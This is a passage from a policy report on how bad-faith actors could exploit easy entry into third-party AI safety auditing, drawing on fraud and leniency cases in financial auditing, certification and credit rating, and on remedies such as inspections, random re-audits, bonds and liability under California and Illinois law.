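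**Help with costs** removes a barrier unrelated to skill. If California's register cost $1 million a year to run and 50 auditors split the bill equally, each would pay $20,000. That is little for a large accounting firm but a lot for a nonprofit with six staff. A fee in proportion to audit income would raise the same money. Computing time, secure offices and insurance cost far more than registration. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed funding for new organisations that want to become evaluators.

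The California panel would fund CalCompute, a public cloud meant to widen access to AI computing, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. Small evaluators could benefit a good deal if the cloud gave them time to run large tests. The surcharge would slightly widen the price gap between thorough and superficial audits, but at a rate of 5%, for example, it would add only $50,000 to a $1 million audit.

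Subsidies can attract people who mainly want the subsidy. An agency can limit this by first paying for applicants to take the skill test, which costs little per applicant once the test cases exist, and then giving larger grants only to those who pass. In the example of 100 applicants, this would reduce the number of grants going to applicants who lack the skill from 70 to 7.

New licensing schemes often exempt people who already work in the trade. Exempting established AI auditing firms would be a mistake, even though they include some of the best evaluators in the world, because the agency needs their test results to set a sensible pass mark. If the most respected evaluators find only half of the planted flaws, the agency will know before it rejects any newcomers that a pass mark of 80% would exclude almost everyone.

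## How bad-faith actors can exploit easy entry

The example of 100 applicants assumed that even those who couldn't do the job wanted to do it. Some applicants won't, and will do only the minimum that the entry rule requires, which on California's register is to submit a form and pay a fee. At a hearing in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The final law partly addresses this objection by stating that registration is not an endorsement.

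All the abuses in the table below have occurred in other industries. They are still conjecture for AI auditors, partly because the first mandatory safety audits don't start until 2028.

| Abuse | Who gains | What an outsider would see | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling clean reports without doing the work | The auditor, and any developer that only wants to pass | Ordinary reports, but too many for the auditor's staff, or in nearly identical words | Financial auditing; alleged in software security |
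| Shopping for a friendly auditor, or setting one up | The developer | A sudden change of auditor, or an auditor with a single client | Car emissions tests, credit ratings, tobacco research |
| Selling worthless auditor credentials | The seller, and auditors who couldn't earn a real credential | An official-sounding certificate that nobody ever fails to get | University degrees |
| Becoming an auditor to get at secrets | A rival, an investor or a foreign government | Probably nothing, or a surprisingly low bid | Financial auditing, by an established partner |
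| Publishing damaging findings for a rival or a cause | Whoever wants the developer to suffer | An alarming report that the developer had no chance to answer | Medical devices |

### Selling clean reports

A sham auditor can undercut honest ones because it doesn't pay for the work a real audit requires. In financial auditing, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner in May 2024 with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. Some papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. At least 75% of the filings relied on work that broke professional standards. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both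 from practising before it.

BF Borgers was a registered accounting firm, and 369 of its clients made filings that relied on its work in that period. An investor in any one of these clients saw an ordinary audit opinion. Someone who counted all the filings would have found about 50 a month and could have asked how the firm managed so many.

The closest case in technology is still disputed. Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies get security reports. The most common kind is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. In March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver accused the company of faking much of this process (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to DeepDelver, Delve gave clients ready-made minutes for board meetings that never happened and published a page listing each client's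 security measures before the client had done any work. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of clients over six months went to the same two audit firms.

According to the client, Delve first asked for $15,000 and said several times that it couldn't go lower without making a loss. When the client threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test. The client had doubts but signed because well-known companies were already customers.

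Delve's founders deny the fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that they called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. They believe the posts' author bought Delve's service under false pretences and stole internal data. But they conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, they apologised to customers, promised a new network of auditors, and offered every customer a free re-audit. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a subsequent class action. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary from the spring of 2026, describes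 the facts as unsettled and such practices as probably not the norm.

Wemoral says that 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error. Delve points out that every company in its business uses policy templates, which could explain some of the repetition. Using a template for a client's password policy is harmless, but using one for the auditor's conclusions would mean that someone had written them before the audit. A customer with only one report could not have known whether its conclusions came from a template, and the question arose only after hundreds of reports leaked.

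If something similar happened in AI, the sham might be a software company rather than an auditor. The company could draft a developer's safety framework, collect the evidence and recommend an auditor that got nearly all its work through such recommendations. The auditor would have more reason to please the software company than the developer. A conflict-of-interest rule that covered only ties between auditors and developers wouldn't apply to this arrangement.

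Audits can also become superficial without any fraud. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) study the European and British laws on auditing online platforms and warn that traditional audit firms could weaken ambitious methods through standard procedures, layers of subcontractors and tight deadlines. An outsider would struggle to tell such an audit from a deliberate sham.

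### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certifier with low standards can mislead people even if it does all the work it promises. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites for up to $7,999 a year, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than those without it.

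Edelman looked up safety ratings for about half a million of the most popular websites from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software entered a fresh email address in each website's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs a site offered and scanned the computer for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

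A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones did, so a visitor who saw it should have become more suspicious. Trustworthy sites were about 0.45 times as likely to have the seal as untrustworthy ones, whereas the skill test in the example of 100 applicants was eight times as likely to admit an able auditor as an unable one.

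The share of TRUSTe members that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy grew over time. It was zero among the first 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000, and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (These figures are lower than the 5.4% because they include less popular sites.) Edelman had no ratings from the early years and applied recent ones to the old membership lists, so the figures show which sites joined and left rather than how any site changed.

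He suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later applicants could exploit because users were slow to notice that the membership had changed, and some may never have noticed. The same could happen to a register of AI auditors if METR and Apollo joined in the first year and sham auditors joined in the third, because developers and journalists would still associate the register with good evaluators.

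TRUSTe rarely punished its members and had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and Edelman's study, but had not required any member to change its practices. It also cleared Gratis Internet, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, since an entry check can turn some applicants away and still admit the wrong ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that users took the seal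 as a general sign of honesty, regardless of its rules. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Later events support him on enforcement. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it advertised, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine's, was better at keeping out bad sites than TRUSTe's. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the data were untrustworthy, or 1%, though with so few sites, the difference from uncertified ones could be chance. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local business bureau with its own admission rules, and staff examined them in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to new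 applicants. Careful admission seems to have kept bad sites out, but the seal didn't attract enough good ones to survive.

### Finding a friendly auditor

A developer can get a clean report on a flawed system even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a careful auditor misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. The developer hires up to five such auditors in turn, stopping at the first pass and withholding the unfavourable reports. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the developer has a 67% chance of getting a pass. With up to ten auditors, the chance is 89%. Outsiders see only the clean report from a respectable firm. Easy entry gives such a developer more auditors to try.

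It is cheaper to go straight to an auditor known for leniency. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied that kind of market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers whose cars fail have to pay for repairs, so most want a pass. The state restricts test prices, so garages have little room to compete on price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which suggests why they were lenient. New garages appear to have used leniency to win their first customers.

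This is a correlation, since nobody assigned competitors to garages at random. But it is hard to explain why garages lost customers whose cars they had failed unless drivers were shopping around. All the garages had state licences, yet the finding about new ones supports Langenbucher's warning about newcomers with little reputation to lose. That makes it the most troubling finding for anyone who wants open entry to AI auditing.

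The evidence on credit ratings is more mixed. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the American market, until a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries and years by Fitch's market share. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies rated company debt higher. Their ratings were also less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default.

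However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. When Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang accounted for lasting differences between industries in a 2015 study, they found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The car tests are therefore better evidence that competition makes testers lenient. They are also more like a legally required audit, because the customer has no use for the result except to pass.

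A developer that can't find a friendly auditor could help create one. American tobacco companies did something similar in 1954, when they founded a research committee and presented it as an independent source of facts about smoking and health. A federal court ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades and that the committee was part of the scheme. California's AB 1405 bars a developer from controlling its auditor, but a developer doesn't need control to get a friendly auditor. A few former employees could wait out the 12-month limit, start an audit firm and sign a long contract with their old employer. The firm would be properly registered, so to detect the problem an outsider would have to notice that it had only one client.

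Only a few auditors can test frontier models, so a developer can't shop around as widely as a New York driver looking for a garage to inspect a car. But because there are also few frontier developers, an auditor that fails one may lose a quarter of its income, while a garage that fails one car loses one customer in thousands.

### Worthless credentials, stolen secrets and hostile findings

If auditors need credentials, somebody will sell credentials that require no skill. Auditors who couldn't earn a better one will buy them, and the seller needs little more than a website. Universities have long had this problem. In 2015 The New York Times reported that Axact, a Pakistani software company, was running hundreds of websites for universities that did not exist, along with some for invented accreditation bodies that vouched for them. An employer who checked whether a degree was accredited could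 have been misled into accepting it.

An AI auditor with such a certificate could truthfully list it on California's register, which includes certificates but doesn't rank them. Readers can at least ask the certifying body what share of candidates fail and who accredits it. The certificate is no evidence of expertise if the certifying body and its accreditor share an address.

Access to confidential information also attracts applicants who want to sell it. A rival or a foreign intelligence service would pay well for what a frontier auditor sees, and an investor would value early news that a model had failed its safety tests. Auditors have sold secrets before. Scott London, a senior partner at the accounting firm KPMG, went to prison in 2014 for passing confidential information about clients to a friend who traded on it. He had worked at the firm for many years, so a background check when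 he was hired would have found nothing.

Easy registration probably adds little to this danger, because developers don't have to give registered auditors access. Developers also have good reason to protect themselves, as OpenAI does by vetting its assessors' teams. Misuse of secrets is unusual among these abuses because the developer wants to keep the bad auditor out as much as the public does. The larger risk may be that a developer uses security as an excuse to reject an honest auditor it finds awkward. If a state assigned auditors, as the California panel suggested, developers would lose some of their power to refuse them, and the state would have to screen them itself.

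Auditors can also act in bad faith by overstating the problems they find. In 2016 the security company MedSec discovered weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, without first telling St. Jude. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's share price would fall and then published the findings. MedSec's pay depended on how well the bet did. Outside researchers disputed one of the demonstrations, but the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed months later that attackers could exploit a transmitter used with the devices, and St. Jude released a fix.

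The motive behind the report was bad, or at least mixed, but an important part of the report was true. Readers of a hostile AI audit would face the same difficulty. An evaluator funded by a rival, or by donors who want AI development to stop, may exaggerate, but it also has a reason to look where a friendlier auditor would not. Readers should ask who paid for the audit, and then whether a second evaluator can reproduce the result.

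A company with something to hide can also conveniently accuse its critics of bad faith. Delve's founders say that a malicious attacker selected and distorted the evidence against them. The affair is an example of a hostile report if they are right, or of sham audits if DeepDelver is right. Examining the leaked reports might settle which it is, but judging DeepDelver's character will not.

### How a subsidy can reward poor auditing

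Governments that want better AI audits may pay for them. *Both eyes open* (Paolo Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what could go wrong.

The model contains 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that decides how to reward the auditors. The auditors move first. Each either invests in good methods, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, or saves the money and catches none. Good methods cost enough that, without government help, an auditor who invests in them loses 1 unit, while one who doesn't breaks even.

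The companies move next. Each sees which kind of auditor it faces and decides whether to develop its systems safely. An unsafe company works faster and is more likely to beat its rivals to market, but it risks a disaster. Some companies are always safe and some never are, but the ones that matter most for the argument are safe only when they face a good auditor.

The government knows less than the companies do. It can't tell good auditors from poor ones unless it later discovers that an auditor missed an unsafe company. Suppose it has 1.2 units to spend per auditor. If the companies are safe only under a good auditor, the auditors' profits are as follows.

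| What the government does | Good auditor's profit | Poor auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Pays every auditor 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pays 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Pays every auditor 1.2, but takes it back after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat subsidy keeps good auditors in business, but a poor auditor gets the same money and doesn't have to spend any of it on good methods. Its profit stays 1 unit higher than a good auditor's however large the subsidy is, so an auditor that cares about profit will take the money and do poor work.

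The bounty fails to reward good auditors, although it appears to be better value because the government pays only for results. Companies behave safely when they expect a good auditor to catch them, so that auditor earns nothing despite having made them safer. A poor auditor faces unsafe companies but can't catch them. Doubling the bounty wouldn't help, because the good auditor would still have nobody to catch.

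Bova and colleagues recommend "Vigilant Incentives", the scheme in the last row. The government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Auditors then earn money for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for detecting it. If poor auditors catch no unsafe companies, the payment only has to exceed the difference in profit between poor and good auditing, which is 1 unit here. More generally, it has to exceed that difference divided by 1 − p², where p is the poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company.

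The researchers let auditors and companies gradually copy whichever of their peers earned more. With bounties, practically no auditors invested in good methods, and companies behaved as if there were no audits. With payments that the government could take back, many auditors invested and companies became safer. Some still drifted back, because auditors grew complacent when all companies were safe, and companies cut corners once auditors did. If companies were unsafe whatever the auditor did, good auditing didn't pay at this level of support, because even a good auditor misses some unsafe companies and loses its payment.

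The poor auditors in this model are lazy rather than corrupt. Bova and colleagues expect that a real developer might pay extra for a lenient auditor. If leniency brought in another 2 units, the extra profit from poor auditing would grow from 1 unit to 3, and the government would have to put more than 3 units at stake for each auditor instead of just over 1. The scheme also works less well when there are only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier.

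The hardest condition to meet is that the government must discover what auditors missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would have to monitor AI incidents and understand the latest systems itself. A government with no AI specialists could announce this scheme but would end up paying a flat subsidy, because it would never find a reason to take the money back.

The model also complicates the advice to judge auditors by the serious problems they have found. Bova and colleagues point out that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if auditors win future work by catching unsafe companies. An auditor whose clients have all become careful would look worse than one whose clients are reckless, and might be tempted to exaggerate a minor fault. Testing auditors on planted flaws avoids this problem, because they can show what they can catch without needing a careless client.

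### Would a market for AI audits favour speed over safety?

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competition among licensed auditors would fail for commercial reasons, even if every auditor were competent. He is criticizing the kind of licensed market that Hadfield and Clark proposed and that Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, defends. In Fathom's version, developers that join get some protection from lawsuits.

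An auditor in this market gains clients by being quick and cheap. One that tests more than the licence requires takes longer and charges more, so the developer goes to a competitor. Auditors would therefore settle at the minimum the government allows. In other markets, customers often correct this. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they will be inside it. Scholl doubts that buyers of AI will be as demanding, since much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. Some buyers might prefer a developer with a lenient auditor because they expect the developer to spend more on features.

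Scholl's main evidence is the conduct of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. If one agency hesitated to award the top rating, the bank could take its business to another. An agency that refused would have immediately lost its share of a booming market, while any penalty for leniency was years away and unlikely to put it out of business. He adds that accounting firms have often received light penalties too. FTX's accountants, for example, paid a $745,000 fine after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

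The rating agencies had official recognition, so a high entry bar did not prevent this failure. The SEC had recognised selected agencies since 1975 and used their ratings in its own rules. That may have made matters worse, because some borrowers needed a recognised agency's rating whether or not investors learned anything from it. The approved auditors in Gujarat and the registered accountants at BF Borgers had also passed an entry check. An entry check can show that auditors are able to do the work, but they may be tempted to skip that work after they pass.

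Defenders of licensed competition answer that a lenient auditor might win clients this year but could lose its licence, and with it the whole business, the next. They also expect competition to produce better tests than a single public inspector would. The model by Bova and colleagues partly supports them. In it, a government regulator prevented more unsafe behaviour than private auditors did, but it also slowed companies down much more when the risks were low enough for society to prefer speed.

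The disagreement depends largely on how soon the government would notice a lenient auditor. Suppose leniency brings an auditor an extra $3 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $12 million. The auditor ends up $6 million worse off if the government revokes its licence after two years, but $18 million better off if that takes ten years. Scholl thinks the rating agencies faced a delay of about a decade. For AI, the strength of the defenders' case depends on how well the government can detect early signs of failure.

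Penalties for developers matter too. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator penalise a developer while keeping it as a client. Scholl notes that Fathom's version leaves this out. An auditor's main penalty would then be to refuse certification and lose the fee, which few firms would do often.

Assigning auditors at random is the obvious way to stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that this would also remove the reward for being better than other auditors, which is the point of having a market. His objection holds for a simple lottery, but a state could weight the lottery by how well auditors do on cases with known flaws, so that one that found 80% of the flaws would get twice as much work as one that found 40%. Auditors would still compete, but on accuracy, and developers' opinions of them would no longer affect their income.

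## Detecting and removing bad auditors

A competent auditor may still sell a clean report without doing the audit if the pay is good and nobody is likely to find out. Supervisors can discourage this by catching more false reports or by punishing each one more severely.

Suppose an auditor earns an extra $200,000 from a false clean report and keeps it even if caught. If supervisors catch 5% of such reports, issuing one is profitable on average unless an auditor who is caught loses more than $4 million. If they catch 25%, that threshold falls to $800,000. In general, false reports are unprofitable only if the loss from being caught exceeds the gain divided by the chance of detection. That loss can include fines, lost clients and a lost licence.

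Fines alone can be far too small to deter false reports. The accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay less than $9,400 for each filing that their fraud affected. Losing the right to practise probably cost them more, but an auditor can lose that only once. If ten false reports bring in $2 million and supervisors have a 40% chance of catching at least one, removal deters the auditor only if it costs more than about $5 million. For 50 reports, with the same fee and detection rate per report, it must cost almost $11 million. After a first discovery, supervisors should therefore search the auditor's old files and add a penalty for every false report they find.

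They have six main tools, listed here in roughly the order in which they would use them:

| Tool | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Firms that practise without registering or after removal | Bad work by registered auditors |
| Complaints and whistleblowers | Invented records, pressure to soften a finding | Mistakes that no insider recognises |
| File inspection | Conclusions without evidence behind them | Good forgeries, dangers the auditor never thought to test |
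| Random re-audits | Results that a second team can't reproduce | Errors that both teams make, disputed judgements |
| Suspension and removal | Future reports by an auditor already found out | Old reports that people still trust, owners who start a new firm |
| Liability | Failures that led to provable harm | Failures that haven't hurt anyone yet, auditors with no money |

### Registers and complaints

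A register is more useful for enforcement if outsiders can see how much work each auditor does. Anyone could have counted BF Borgers' filings, because American companies' filings are public and name the auditor. California's register won't allow such a count. AB 1405 requires auditors to show their registration number in advertisements and correct their published details within 90 days of a material change, but they don't have to list their clients or say how many audits they have signed. Their reports go to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can write further rules. If it made the register show each auditor's staff numbers and audits per year, a journalist could notice that a firm of three people had signed 40 audits.

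Insiders often know about fraud that leaves no public trace. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported that tips exposed 43% of the workplace frauds it studied, and that more than half of those tips came from employees. AB 1405 lets anyone report a registered auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. The agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards. The bill also bars auditors from punishing employees who report a reasonable suspicion and from using employment contracts to silence them.

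This protection covers only the auditor's own employees. A developer's employee may be the only person who knows that the audit team saw doctored records. That employee would need protection from another law. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

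California's agency may investigate complaints but doesn't have to. The law has no provision for routine inspections, so an auditor whose staff and clients are content could go unexamined for years.

### Inspecting the files

The best-known inspector of auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Accounting firms must register with it to audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

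The board's inspectors choose a sample of finished audits, mostly ones where they expect problems, then read the working papers and question the staff. If a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, they describe the audit in Part I.A of a public report that doesn't name the client. The share of inspected audits that end up there is the firm's deficiency rate. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The board keeps criticism of a firm's internal quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. It can also fine firms and revoke their registration.

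The combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. It was 8% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. For all inspected firms together, the PCAOB reported 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. Audits of brokerages did worst, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025.

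A falling deficiency rate can mean that audits have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the number of seriously deficient audits at Ernst & Young fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in a year, a drop too large to attribute to chance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the big firms' combined rate would have been 17% if it had followed the trend since 2022, but it was 8%. It adds that the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but has said nothing about this one. Meanwhile, the PCAOB's leadership has been replaced and its budget cut, as Ellis reported in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (2026). This does not prove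 that inspectors became more lenient, but whoever inspects AI auditors should publish how many hours they spent and how they chose the files, so that readers can compare one year with the next.

Research on inspection itself is more encouraging. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for public companies after the 2002 reform. Those that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors that could be inspected gave more of these warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls. Countries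 that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but both studies suggest that the prospect of inspection improves audits. The published inspection reports seem to matter less. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found no sign that clients used them to judge quality.

Inspectors of frontier AI audits could examine every file, since there might be only a dozen audits a year. They would find it harder to decide how much evidence is enough, because they lack the detailed auditing standards that financial inspectors apply. They would also need their own model testers.

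Inspectors also need files to inspect. California requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The law passed by the Illinois General Assembly, by contrast, lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, stop auditors from keeping material, and make them work on the developer's premises. The developer, not the auditor, must keep the full report, and the state receives a redacted copy. An inspector who visited the auditor a year later might find few papers. The state could fix this by making developers store a sealed copy of everything the auditor relied on.

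Illinois, however, has no inspectors to send and no register to remove an auditor from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the Act's duties fall on developers. Even if the attorney general could win the full $1 million from an auditor, the office would have to catch more than one in five false reports for the expected penalty to exceed a gain of $200,000 per report.

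### Repeating audits at random

Files can look complete when the results in them are wrong, so supervisors also need to repeat some of the work. Re-checks were part of the set of reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. For an AI audit, the developer would have to preserve the exact model version, its tools and the test environment, or anyone repeating the audit would be testing a different system.

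One re-audit can expose a fraud if it shows that the auditor never ran the tests. Carelessness takes longer to prove, because careful auditors miss flaws too. In the invented example at the start of this report, one in six of the careful auditor's clean reports covered a flawed system, compared with nearly half of the careless one's. Suppose supervisors re-audit ten clean reports from each auditor, find every flaw, and act against anyone who passed four or more flawed systems. They will catch a careless auditor 78% of the time and wrongly accuse a careful one 7% of the time. At $300,000 each, ten re-audits cost $3 million per auditor, and a specialist might need years to write ten clean reports. Planted flaws are a cheaper way to measure skill, so supervisors should use re-audits mainly to look for invented results and gross errors.

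Even then, re-auditing is expensive. If re-audits expose 80% of the false reports they check, supervisors must re-audit about 6% of all reports to catch 5% of the false ones. Averaged over all reports, including those not re-audited, this costs $18,750 per report. To catch 25%, they must re-audit 31% of all reports, which raises the average to about $94,000 per report.

### Suspending and removing auditors

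Under AB 1405, any violation is grounds for removing an auditor from California's register and referring the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. The agency must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. A chance to correct is fair for lapses such as an outdated address, but a firm that invented test results can't undo what it did. The law sets no fines, and it doesn't say whether the owner of a removed firm may register a new one. The agency's rules should specify how to handle violations that can't be corrected and whether these owners may register again. If the suspect is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back to the agency.

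The agency has more tools for supervising independent verification organizations. SB 813 requires it to write procedures for suspending or ending their status. The grounds it must consider include false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an organization's integrity, objectivity or competence. The competence ground matters most because it would let the agency remove an honest auditor that kept missing flaws. Each organization must also summarize its methods in a yearly report.

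A regulator may hesitate to use these powers when there are few auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients after the scandal, and Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, for fear of leaving too few. Frontier auditors may therefore find smaller penalties more believable. A regulator could suspend the lead auditor instead of the firm, bar the firm from one kind of audit, or require a second firm to countersign its reports for a year. It should also flag the firm's earlier reports on the register, since people may still be relying on them.

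### Auditors with nothing to lose

A new firm with $300,000 in the bank and no reputation can't lose $4 million. If supervisors catch it issuing false reports, the owners can let it go bankrupt. To deter such a firm by inspection alone, supervisors would have to catch more than two-thirds of its false reports, which would mean re-auditing at least 83% of all its reports.

The firm could instead post a bond, a sum that a guarantor promises to pay if the firm breaks the rules. To bring the total at stake to $4 million, the bond would have to be $3.7 million. If the guarantor charged 3% a year, the firm would pay $111,000 a year, which is a lot for a six-person evaluator, and an honest newcomer would pay as much as a sham one. But if supervisors caught 25% of false reports, a $500,000 bond costing $15,000 a year would be enough. Spending more on detection therefore makes it cheaper for able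 newcomers to enter, as long as they don't have to pay for the re-audits.

Insurance is a weaker deterrent than a bond because the insurer, not the auditor, bears the loss. The insurer can still raise the auditor's premium or refuse cover after a bad inspection. Insurance helps compensate victims, but policies usually exclude deliberate fraud.

Small auditors could also insure each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) mention that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutual insurers, and suggest that shared exposure would give AI companies a reason to monitor their peers. Auditors in a mutual would have the same reason, but they could also use their say in who joins to keep out competitors. A state could avoid this by setting the bond itself, starting high and lowering it after each successful re-audit.

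### Making auditors liable

Someone harmed by an AI system might sue the auditor that approved it. Under a negligence rule, the auditor pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it did everything right. Strict liability spares courts from deciding what a careful auditor would have done. The auditor and developer also can't waive it in their contract, because the victims never signed that contract.

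Langenbucher argues that this suits AI auditors badly. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, unlike "going concern" in accounting, so courts might judge an audit by standards that emerged only after it. Auditors would protect themselves by demanding excessive precautions. They also see only part of a developer's work, so the developer can usually prevent harm more cheaply. And if auditors can't tell honest developers from dishonest ones, they will charge everyone for the average risk, which may drive honest developers away. The sums support her argument. An auditor that charged $1 million per audit would need the fees from 1,000 audits to pay for a single $1 billion disaster, the level Illinois calls catastrophic.

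Her main example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certification firm TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP under EU rules. A woman who sued TÜV argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to examine such records or make unannounced visits, and left the question of damages to national courts. German courts cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. The EU later required unannounced visits.

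Langenbucher would rely on transparency and governance rules instead. Auditors would publish their testing methods and standards, and each audit would produce a short certificate or score without revealing the developer's secrets. Auditors would need accreditation and independence from their clients. Developers would have a committee or board member who understood both the technology and the law, so auditors could report to someone other than the managers they were checking. She accepts that publishing methods reduces their commercial value and could lock in standards too early.

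These rules would help honest auditors do better work, but readers learn little from a published method and score if the auditor never ran the tests. Her objections are also stronger against strict liability than against negligence. Even without a settled definition of fairness, a court can decide that copying last year's working papers is careless. An auditor can also be deterred without having to pay for a whole catastrophe. Damages for negligence could be capped at several million dollars, which would be easier to insure and would still exceed the $4 million in the example. But victims can sue only after harm occurs. If one false report in 100 led to a successful lawsuit, the auditor would have to stand to lose more than $20 million to be deterred. Liability therefore works better as an addition to inspection than as a replacement for it.

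### Putting an insurer's money at risk

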